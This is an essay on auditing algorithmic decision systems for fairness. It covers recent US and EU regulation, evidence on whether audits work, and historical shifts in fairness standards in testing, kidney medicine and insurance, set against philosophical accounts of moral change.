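The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and does not require impact assessments or yearly reviews. Instead, organisations must tell people when a system materially influences an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable. Developers must notify their customers of material updates, but the bill does not require anyone to retest the system after one.

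These rights could help someone whose record contains an error, but they are a poor substitute for an audit, because a rejected applicant sees only her own decision and cannot tell whether the system rejects her group more often than others. The new act does require organisations to keep records for three years. These records, which might include version numbers and change logs, could make it easier to investigate a discrimination claim under Colorado's existing laws, which still apply. The start date for enforcement is uncertain. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce either act until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

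**The European Union.** The AI Act comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still complies. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, which partly answers the objection about cost. But the article does not specify what finding should prompt a review. Liu points out that the Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check before release, only when someone substantially modifies the system. A provider could therefore record a growing gap for years without the Act clearly requiring a new assessment.

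The article also exempts sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement users. An auditor would need that data to detect the feedback loops in predictive policing.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so providers may have only three months to use them before the duties apply. The guidance could still recommend limits that trigger a review.

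Courts and settlements can impose stricter schedules on a single company. In June 2022 Meta settled a federal case about discrimination in how it delivered housing advertisements. Liu notes that the company had to report to an independent reviewer every four months against numeric targets, under court oversight that lasted until June 2026. The schedule was still fixed, but it was three times as frequent as New York's, and Meta could miss the targets. A 2024 settlement with SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, instead requires a review when the product changes. SafeRent must have a third party validate any new screening score before using it.

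### Whether audits change anything

The best-known evidence that an audit can improve products comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and reported that their software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again and added Amazon and Kairos. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in 2018. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

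Public naming is a plausible reason for the difference, but the comparison covers only five companies. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the same way before, so they may have improved too. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and a better score on that test does not guarantee better results elsewhere.

Later tests of a different task, matching a face to a known person, show that large gaps can persist. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search for faces in a national database. The results became public in December 2025. In searches for people who were not in the database, the software at a low threshold wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision the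 following month because forces complained of getting fewer leads.

The contrast with Meta suggests that an audit has more effect when somebody outside the organisation can insist on a result. New York's law gives nobody that power. It makes employers publish a number but sets no limit for it, so it relies on embarrassment, which cannot work if most employers publish nothing.

### Who should do the audit

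Outsiders cannot easily monitor a system month by month, so an organisation's own staff or its vendor will usually have to do it. Someone else should do the periodic audit, because the auditor should question choices that the staff or vendor made. New York's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

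The pymetrics case suggests that readers should be at least as wary of an audit's scope as of who paid for it. The company paid its auditors, and their methods still seem sound, but they did not examine how its models treated real applicants, where later researchers found adverse impact. A published audit should therefore state who set its scope and what they excluded.

Independent auditors also need access to be of much use. Bommasani and colleagues depended on pymetrics to share its records, and their access ended on 31 December 2025, so they could not use the same arrangement to check whether the gaps have since closed. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies' contracts with vendors require independent testing and access to change logs and incident reports. A private employer could do the same, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

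Their deeper objection is that even an independent audit can approve a system whose purpose is wrong. If an institution chooses a harmful goal and the auditor only tests how evenly the system pursues it, a good result gives the goal unearned authority. They call this "bias laundering", and note that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy. More frequent audits would only repeat the approval. They propose that auditors always ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want the people affected to have a say in the goal before the system is used.

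Asking those questions does not ensure that anyone acts on the answers. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check even though its council of benefit recipients had objected from the start, and ended it only because of the pilot's results. Those results did not settle the council's objection, and the city would probably have kept the system if the model had been accurate and its errors evenly spread.

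## When the accepted standard of fairness has changed

A system that passes its audits can later be judged unfair if people reject the standard the auditors apply. People have rejected accepted standards in employment testing, medicine and insurance, where institutions have long scored people by formula. Careful people defended each of the old rules as fair, and some still do. In the United States, another long-standing rule, liability for disparate impact, is now losing official support.

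### Competing definitions of a fair test

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American psychometricians spent about a decade trying to define a fair test. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found that the psychometricians had arrived at most of the measures that computer scientists rediscovered forty years later.

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first influential definition of test bias in the 1960s. Under her definition, a test is biased if a single prediction formula for everyone gives predictions that are consistently too low or too high for one group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

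Robert Thorndike objected that this definition treats the outcome, such as grades or supervisors' ratings, as a perfect measure. He also wanted to judge how an institution uses a test, not only the test itself. Under his own definition, the number selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. If 500 applicants from group A and 300 from group B would succeed, an employer that selects 500 from A should select 300 from B.

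In 1971 Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form. He asked how strongly test scores could correlate with group membership before a test became unfair. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance:

| Definition | Correlation allowed between group and score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
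| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on scores among people who perform equally well | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scores are unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

The definitions disagree more when the test predicts performance less well. If scores correlated with performance at only 0.25, Cleary's definition would allow 0.8 and the third definition only 0.05. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions in 2016.

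Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal precision that year but did not recommend it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered what is now called equalized odds. Research on such definitions then almost stopped. Several of the researchers had concluded that each definition contained a value judgement that statistics could not settle, and Petersen and Novick thought that enforcing parity between groups could even legitimize the discrimination it was meant to correct. In 2001, Cole wrote that the testing profession had never agreed on how to determine whether a test is fair, and that its views often differed from the public's.

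### Scoring an aptitude test within racial groups

While the profession was still divided, the US Employment Service had to choose a rule for using test scores. State job centres could use its General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which applicants to refer to employers. By 1980 the agency believed the test predicted performance in almost every job. But on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Referring people by raw score would have exposed employers to disparate-impact claims.

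The agency therefore ranked applicants only against members of their own group, which critics called race-norming. Gottfredson, who opposed the practice, reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that for many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Employers received the percentiles without the applicants' race.

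In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue over the practice. The two sides agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding it until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. The committee's 1989 report includes a chapter on the scoring, National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, which illustrates the problem with a study of 136 carpenters. All of them already had the job, and their supervisors had rated their work. Gottfredson later simulated what would happen if the Black carpenters' scores were raised until good workers of both races had about the same chance of passing. The two sets of counts give these rates:

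| | White carpenters | Black carpenters | Black carpenters, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 45 | 45 |
| Passed the test | 76% | 29% | 69% |
| True positive rate | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| Precision | 87% | 62% | 45% |

Before the adjustment, the test would have excluded half of the good Black carpenters but only 15% of the good white ones. However, Black carpenters who passed were less likely to be good workers than white carpenters who passed. The test was therefore unfair to Black carpenters by the first comparison and to white carpenters by the second.

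The committee gave more weight to the first comparison. It argued that a test's flaws should not mostly harm groups already burdened by discrimination. It also estimated that the adjustment would only slightly weaken the test's prediction of job performance. If job centres referred 20% of majority applicants by raw score, they would refer only about 4% of minority applicants. Scoring within groups would raise that to 20%, while the correlation between scores and job performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favourable assumptions, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18, a drop that could matter to an employer with 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

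The committee suggested an alternative that depended on how well the test worked. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the correlation between scores and performance, each minority applicant would receive:

adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

With r at 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the gap. With a perfect test it would be zero.

Gottfredson objected that calling good white and good Black workers equally able hid a real difference, since the white workers tended to perform better in the committee's data. She also objected that low scorers of every race were more likely to be wrongly rejected, but only Black and Hispanic applicants received an adjustment. Finally, because job centres referred the highest scorers first, the adjustment mostly helped minority applicants who already had fairly high scores, not the people whose wrongful rejection had justified it. This last objection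 seems the strongest, because the committee's estimates address the concern about productivity but do not show that the adjustment reached the people it was meant to help.

Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article published that January, attacked the score adjustments as secret manipulation of results. The sponsors of a new civil rights bill were already struggling to rebut claims that it would create quotas, and they agreed to ban score adjustments based on race or sex. Both parties supported the ban, which became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The committee had called adjustments scientifically justified two years earlier, and no new discovery about the test led to the ban.

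The same act wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, so employers still had a reason to worry about unequal results even though Congress had banned one of the most direct ways to prevent them. The ban still rules out separate thresholds for each group.

### Race in the kidney-function equation

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by how fast they filter blood. Measuring this rate directly is slow, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation published in 2009 used creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

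The multiplier was meant to make the estimates more accurate. Black participants in the studies behind the equation had more creatinine, on average, than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. Without the multiplier, the equation would have underestimated their kidney function. Some researchers attributed the difference to muscle mass, but the evidence for that was weak.

The multiplier could also delay a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated rate falls to 20 or below. At an unadjusted rate of 18, a patient who was not Black could start building up waiting time, but a Black patient could not, because the multiplier raised the rate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159). A Black patient's unadjusted rate had to fall to about 17.3 to qualify.

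In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race. The developers had refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the race multiplier, so its results usually fall between the two old ones. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives 18.0 without the multiplier and 20.9 with it. The 2021 equation gives 19.1, whatever his race.

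Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the estimates with direct measurements. The median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, were:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
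| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation increased the difference in error between the groups from 3.2 to 7.5. The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, while the new one makes them look sicker. An auditor who required equal errors would have preferred the old equation, from 2009, but the task force gave more weight to removing race, a social category that doctors often assigned by looking at the patient, from a medical calculation. A second blood marker, cystatin C, makes this conflict less severe, because equations that used both markers without race were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

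The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Some would have received one anyway. The change did not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving some patients up the list made others wait longer.

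Critics object that a lower estimate can hurt a patient in other decisions. It may lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug, or it may exclude the patient from a clinical trial or from donating a kidney. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine advised European laboratories not to adopt the 2021 equation because it overestimates kidney function in their mostly white populations. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about whether a late transplant is worse than an unnecessary restriction on treatment.

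### Sex in insurance prices

A 2004 European directive barred insurers from using sex to set individual prices, but it let member states allow different prices for men and women if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged Belgium's use of this exception. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck the exception down, with effect from 21 December 2012.

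The court objected that the exception had no end date, so insurers could keep charging unequal prices indefinitely under a law whose purpose was equal treatment. It did not dispute the insurers' statistics.

The actuarial case for the old rule is that each customer should pay for the risk they bring. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 men whose claims cost an average of €900 a year and 1,000 women whose claims cost €500. Separate prices, ignoring overheads and profit, would be €900 and €500. A single price would be €700, so each woman would pay €200 more than her group's average cost. If 250 women then gave up their cover, the average cost would rise:

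(1,000 × €900 + 750 × €500) / 1,750 = €729

The higher price could drive more women away, which actuaries call adverse selection. This is less of a danger in compulsory car insurance than in voluntary products such as life insurance. But a single price favours women in lifetime pensions, which cost more to provide for them because they live longer on average.

The case against sex-based pricing is that sex is a proxy for things insurers could measure more directly, such as how far and how carefully someone drives. Juliane Kokott, the court's Advocate General, made this argument before the ruling and compared pricing by sex with pricing by race. Pricing by sex also charges a careful young man for the average risk of young men, which he can't control. But measuring driving more directly costs money, can intrude on privacy, and may not explain the whole difference in risk.

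Insurers could still use other risk factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British car insurance quotes from before and after the ruling, and found signs that insurers had begun to use occupation as a proxy for sex when pricing young drivers. Prices for young drivers in male-dominated jobs rose relative to prices for those in female-dominated jobs.

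Other legislators and regulators have drawn the line elsewhere. Many US states still let car insurers use sex, while California banned it from 2019.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact, a disputed doctrine that auditors of US hiring systems have used for decades, dates from *Griggs* in 1971. Its supporters argue that a requirement can exclude a group for no good reason even if nobody intended it to, and that intent is hard to prove even when it exists. In 1978, federal agencies turned the doctrine into practical guidelines, including the four-fifths rule.

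Opposition is also old. Gottfredson argued in 1994 that even valid tests will usually produce unequal results as long as groups differ in job-related skills. This puts employers in the same position as the fire department in *Ricci*.

President Trump made this opposition federal policy on 23 April 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14281. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules and began repealing such rules for organisations that receive federal money. CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at Disparate Impact* quotes the order as calling the doctrine part of a "pernicious movement" away from equal opportunity and towards predetermined results. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* argues that the order misunderstands the law, and adds that agencies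 were pushed to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift settlements already won.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 went further, because it reinterpreted the statute instead of just giving it a lower priority. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three changes to how a claim would work:

1. Employers would need only a rational business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise.
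2. Workers would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, and that outside factors or other practices did not.
3. Workers would have to identify an alternative that is less harmful and serves the employer's purpose equally well.

The last condition is close to existing law. The first two would make claims about software much harder. Even with access to millions of pymetrics recommendations, Bommasani and colleagues could not determine what caused the gaps they found, and a rejected applicant would have far less data. Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make workplace discrimination harder to prove.

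Other agencies followed. In July 2026 the Education Department began treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) describes that guidance as a set of best practices for employers.

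When the EEOC voted on 8 December to drop the four-fifths rule, it also voted to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) notes that the commission had used these reports to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, the government will find it harder to notice a pattern that no individual applicant can see.

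The law itself has changed much less than its enforcement:

| Source of the rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Still allows disparate-impact claims |
| *Griggs* | Still binding on lower courts |
| Federal agencies | Have largely abandoned the doctrine |
| Private lawsuits | Still possible |
| State laws | Still in force, but the order told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them |

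*Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*, from the law firm Hinshaw, therefore advises employers to keep managing the risk. An employer that stops checking its selection rates because the EEOC no longer focuses on them could still lose a private lawsuit over them.

The Supreme Court could change the standard of fairness further. The Montgomery County school admissions case concerns intentional discrimination, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect employment. Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants, but Balingit reports that their share of admissions fell after the district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools. Whether they suffered a disparate impact therefore depends on whether the court compares their share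 of admissions with their share of applicants or with their share of earlier admissions. Every auditor of selection rates has to make the same choice.

### How fast attitudes have moved

Polls provide some evidence of how quickly a moral standard can shift. Gallup, whose polls usually sample about 1,000 US adults, found that 4% approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958 and 94% did in 2021. Support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. By 2025 it had slipped to 68% overall, and among Republicans it had fallen to 41%, from 55% in 2022.

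In a larger study published in 2022, Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji used 7.1 million tests that Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. In some tests, people stated which group they preferred. Others measured how quickly people paired each group with good and bad words.

On the direct questions, bias fell for all six traits studied, from a 22% drop for age to a 98% drop for race. On the pairing tests, it fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight. Visitors to the website chose to take part, so they do not represent the country. People may also have become less willing to admit a preference. The slower change on the pairing tests is consistent with that, though those tests measure people's beliefs imperfectly.

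Concern for others can also decline. *Our shifting moral landscape*, an opinion post in Scientific American, cites research by Sara Konrath and colleagues in which US college students' self-reported empathy fell over about 40 years. The post adds that the causes of moral change are hard to study because psychologists usually work on much shorter timescales.

Surveys of attitudes toward a group don't reliably predict which fairness rule people will accept. Someone can think well of a group and still oppose a scoring rule that benefits it. Gallup recorded rising approval of interracial marriage in the decades before 1991, yet the public strongly supported the ban on adjusting scores by race. The Employment Service could not have learned from a poll about marriage that its rule was in danger.

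A poll, a statute or a court ruling cannot show that a newer standard is better than the one it replaced. The 1991 ban made selection fairer by Gottfredson's standard but less fair by the National Academy committee's, because able minority workers were again more likely to miss out. Both sides knew which rule came later, but they still disagreed.

### Signs that a rule was in trouble

An auditor could have found public evidence of trouble years before each of these changes:

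| Rule | Early sign | Change | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring within racial groups | The Justice Department threatened to sue in 1986 | Ban in 1991 | 5 |
| Race in the kidney equation | A Boston hospital stopped using the multiplier in 2017 | New equation in 2021 | 4 |
| Sex in insurance prices | The European Commission proposed a ban in 2003 | Court ruling in 2011 | 8 |
| Disparate-impact liability | Justice Antonin Scalia questioned its constitutionality in *Ricci* in 2009 | Executive order in 2025 | 16 |

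In the first three cases, the rule's defenders agreed that institutions should not treat people differently because of race or sex, but they justified the rule as an exception on statistical grounds. Once critics persuaded a legislature, court or profession that this justification was not good enough, the rule had little other support. An auditor can look for the same weakness by asking which exception a system relies on, who objects to it, and who has the power to end it.

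Disparate impact fits this pattern less well. Its supporters and opponents both appeal to equal treatment, but they disagree about whether equal treatment requires looking at results. In a dispute like this, an auditor learns more from court cases and changes of government than from weaknesses in the statistics.

These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969, and the NAACP demanded one in 1974 for tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Institutions still use standardized tests widely, so an auditor who had predicted from these demands that the tests would be abandoned would have been wrong. The four rules were chosen because they changed, so they cannot show how often objections succeed. Still, when a body with power over a rule objects to it, that is a good reason to calculate now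 how the system would perform without that rule. A hospital that had done this in 2017 would have known which of its patients the multiplier was keeping off the transplant list.

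## What moral change means for a fairness criterion

A fairness criterion is the written rule that an organisation holds a system to. It names a measure, the groups to compare and the largest gap allowed between them. Accepted standards can change as much as those for kidney tests and insurance prices did, so an organisation needs to know how much authority its criterion has and when to rewrite it.

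### The moving-target argument

Birhane and Cummins (2019) argue in *Algorithmic Injustices* that what a society considers fair changes over time, so nobody can solve the problem of fairness once and for all. They want people who build decision systems to treat their definitions of bias and fairness as "partially-open", meaning open to revision as circumstances change. They also want the work to start with the people a system harms most.

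Their argument about change has four steps:

1. What a society considers fair changes over time.
2. Therefore, what is fair changes over time.
3. Therefore, no definition of fairness is final.
4. Therefore, people should keep their definitions open to revision.

There is plenty of evidence for step 1, but step 2 does not follow from it. Doctors used to blame most stomach ulcers on stress and now blame most of them on bacteria or painkillers, but the causes of ulcers did not change when doctors changed their minds. Step 2 also requires the premise that being fair is the same as being considered fair, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

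Some writers on technology and morality avoid assuming that right and wrong themselves change. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* limits its subject to how people's understanding of right and wrong changes. *Not a Good Fix* also distinguishes changes in values from changes in people's convictions about them. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, applies the distinction to the birth control pill in the Netherlands. Dutch views on sex changed a great deal after the pill arrived in the early 1960s. But van de Poel sees nothing in the case that would have made the same conduct wrong before the pill and acceptable after it, though he thinks such a change is possible in principle.

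Step 4 does not depend on step 2. If earlier societies were sure of their standards and mistaken, people today may be mistaken too, which is reason enough to keep a criterion open to revision. Birhane and Cummins's practical advice therefore holds even if fairness itself never changes. However, how an organisation should revise its criterion does depend on step 2. If fairness follows opinion, the organisation should keep its criterion in line with opinion. If opinion can be wrong, doing so could make the system less fair.

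### Standards that societies make

Moral relativists hold that whether something is right depends on the standards of a society or group. Isufi, Poje and colleagues (2022) defend a similar view in *Prismal view of ethics*. They describe ethics as norms and conventions that help groups cooperate, rest on social consensus and change with circumstances. On the simplest version of relativism, charging men more than women for car insurance was fair in 2010, when European law still allowed it, and became unfair when the standard changed.

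This view easily explains why standards differ between places and periods, but it implies that reformers are wrong until most people agree with them. Anyone who called the insurer's prices unfair while most people accepted them would have been wrong by definition. The view also leaves open whose consensus counts. When the US Justice Department and the Employment Service disagreed about scoring within racial groups, there was no American consensus for either to appeal to.

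Consensus is also hard to observe. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others support it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys found low support for female genital cutting even though the practice was widespread. A relativist has to decide whether a society's standard is the one people follow or the one they privately believe in.

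Constructivists agree that people make moral standards, but they judge a rule by whether people would accept it under the right conditions, such as being fully informed or not knowing which group they belong to. In the earlier insurance example, separate prices were €900 for men and €500 for women, and a single price was €700. People who did not know their own sex might well prefer a certain €700 to an even chance of paying €900 or €500. If so, on this view, separate prices were unfair in 2010 regardless of what most people thought at the time.

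Choosing the conditions is difficult. Van de Poel discusses a proposal by the philosopher Graham Oddie in which people who care about one another adjust their desires until they all want the same thing. If one member of the group is an egoist, everybody else may end up wanting whatever the egoist wants. People seem to need some idea of fairness before they can recognise a fair procedure.

### Standards that people discover

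Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends realism by arguing that values have moved over the centuries towards liberalism, by which he means moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Torture was once an accepted method of investigation, but most of the world has abolished it. Slavery is now illegal in every country.

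Sceptics say that moral beliefs come from emotion, culture and genes, none of which reliably leads to the truth. Huemer, a moral realist, replies that these causes cannot explain why values have moved so widely in one direction, whereas the movement makes sense if people have slowly discovered that liberal values are correct. He accepts, though, that most moral beliefs may not amount to knowledge and that a society may need centuries to gain the moral knowledge it has.

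*The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams, 1999) describes discovery as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, which they then put into practice. The European ruling on insurance fits this description because the court applied a principle of equal treatment that the law already contained. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* objects that insight does not always come first. For example, Dutch doctors were willing to prescribe the pill partly because it was reliable enough to prevent abortions, and its wide use then helped loosen sexual morality.

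For a realist, the insurer's prices were either fair all along or unfair all along, and the court could not change that. Even if the prices were unfair, the insurer may have an excuse. Isufi and colleagues point out that people don't usually blame a surgeon for a decision that looks wrong only because of later information. A system can therefore be unfair without its owner being to blame. For example, transplant hospitals credited Black patients with the waiting time they had lost, and could do so without deciding that any doctor had acted badly.

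Huemer's trend may have other causes. Van de Poel describes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who grow up without scarcity care more about freedom and less about material security. If Inglehart is right, rising wealth could have made societies more liberal whether or not liberalism is correct. A realist might answer that security helps people see moral truths, but we cannot tell from the trend alone which explanation is right.

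Even if Huemer is right, his conclusion is too general to determine which fairness criterion is right. Gottfredson and the National Academy committee could both accept that people are morally equal and still disagree about whether that equality required adjusting Black applicants' test scores.

### Telling progress from mere change

Calling a change progress can look circular, because people judge the past by present standards and so find the present better. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, replies that progress means changes a person considers improvements for a good reason, such as better knowledge or reasoning, rather than whatever opinion comes next. He admits that this will not persuade someone who sees even the acceptance of homosexuality as a random change. But his definition suggests that an organisation that wants to replace its fairness criterion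 should be able to give a reason other than that more people now prefer the new one.

*What Is Moral Progress?* (Buchanan and Powell, 2018) uses a stricter definition, under which a moral improvement is progress in the full sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or comes from using them. Property tax in Cook County's southern suburbs became fairer while official values were frozen, but only because house prices changed, so this improvement was not progress in the full sense. The same is true when an employer's hiring gap closes because different people applied, and that gap could easily reopen.

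Another chapter, *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, warns that apparent progress may turn out not to be progress once its long-term effects are clear. Its example is abandoning the norm against unmarried women having children. The chapter suggests that keeping the norm might have been better overall in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support. It also objects to forms of moral realism that would require people to be able to discern all the moral facts already. Huemer's modest version avoids this objection, but someone who admits that much moral knowledge is still missing cannot be sure that the latest change is progress.

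Van de Poel classifies changes in values as progress, regress, neutral or uncertain. "Uncertain" seems right for many changes in fairness criteria, at least at first. The 2021 kidney equation is one example, because its benefits for transplant candidates are hard to weigh against its possible harms in other treatment decisions.

### Standards as tools

Pragmatists treat standards as tools for dealing with problems. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) develops this view from the work of the philosopher John Dewey. In this account, value change starts when a situation feels wrong before anyone can say why. People use the values they already have to work out the problem, and then try a solution. If the solution works in similar situations, they may come to understand those values differently.

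One of their examples is Google Glass, glasses with a camera that Google introduced in 2013. Google presented privacy as wearers' control over their own data. That did not protect other people in a restaurant or changing room, who could not tell whether the glasses were filming them. In response, people developed ideas of privacy that also covered bystanders.

On a pragmatist view, setting separate prices for men and women was a workable answer to the problem of pricing risk as insurers then understood it, but anyone it harmed could challenge it. A fairness criterion, on this view, is a kind of hypothesis that holding a system to a rule will prevent a particular harm. The hypothesis is wrong if the harm continues, so opinion alone does not decide whether it is correct.

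The pragmatist account has two weaknesses. It relies on someone noticing a problem, which rejected applicants can rarely do without an audit. People who had different problems in mind may also disagree about whether a solution has worked, as supporters and critics of the new kidney equation did.

Pragmatism still gives an organisation the most practical guidance, because the organisation can use it to decide what to check. But its users also need the realist's warning that everyone involved could be satisfied with a rule and still be wrong.

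### Whether majority opinion settles the matter

Majority opinion can settle a fairness criterion only under simple relativism, and only if a society's standard is whatever most of its members believe. A constructivist requires agreement that meets certain conditions. A realist can treat wide agreement as evidence, especially when people reached it after learning more, and a pragmatist can treat complaints as evidence that a rule is failing. Van de Poel similarly distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability, and surveys and behaviour can show only the first.

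Letting a majority decide also has a practical problem, because protected groups are often minorities and would have the least say over a rule meant to protect them. Yet an organisation's own moral view has no special authority either. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* discusses a lending algorithm that, like the one described earlier, is accurate but reflects past injustice. The paper opposes imposing an egalitarian account of bias on everyone.

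Leaving the algorithm unchanged would also be a choice. *Five views on the foundations of data science* attributes to Birhane the view that modelling the data as they are reflects values as much as correcting them does, and that developers should not make such choices alone. An organisation has to respect any limits that democratic law sets. Within those limits, it should be able to explain its fairness criterion to the people affected by its errors.

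### Four kinds of change

People who say that a standard has changed may mean different things, and their meaning affects what evidence they need and which part of the criterion to rewrite.

| Kind of change | Example | What may need rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Researchers found that cost understated how sick Black patients were | The label or another measurement |
| A new application of an old principle | The European court applied equal treatment to insurance prices | The decisions or inputs the criterion covers |
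| A new ranking of principles | The kidney task force put removing race ahead of equal errors | The measure or the permitted gap |
| A newly recognised group or wrong | Internet users demanded the removal of damaging old information about them | The groups compared or the harms counted |

**New facts** do not change the principle. The care-management study gave anyone who already wanted to help the sickest patients a reason to change the label.

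**A new application** extends or reinterprets a principle that people already accept. Van de Poel and Kudina imagine a hungry woman, Jane, who shares four slices of bread with her brother. She believes in sharing fairly, which at first might suggest two slices each, but after considering how hungry each of them is, she decides to take three. If many people reached similar conclusions in other situations, the general idea of a fair share could change from equal amounts to amounts based on need.

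The ranking of principles can change while the principles themselves stay the same, and it can later change back. Van de Poel and Kudina cite research suggesting that health and safety gained importance relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare early in the coronavirus pandemic, then lost some of that importance. An organisation that rewrote a permanent criterion in the first months might soon have had to rewrite it again.

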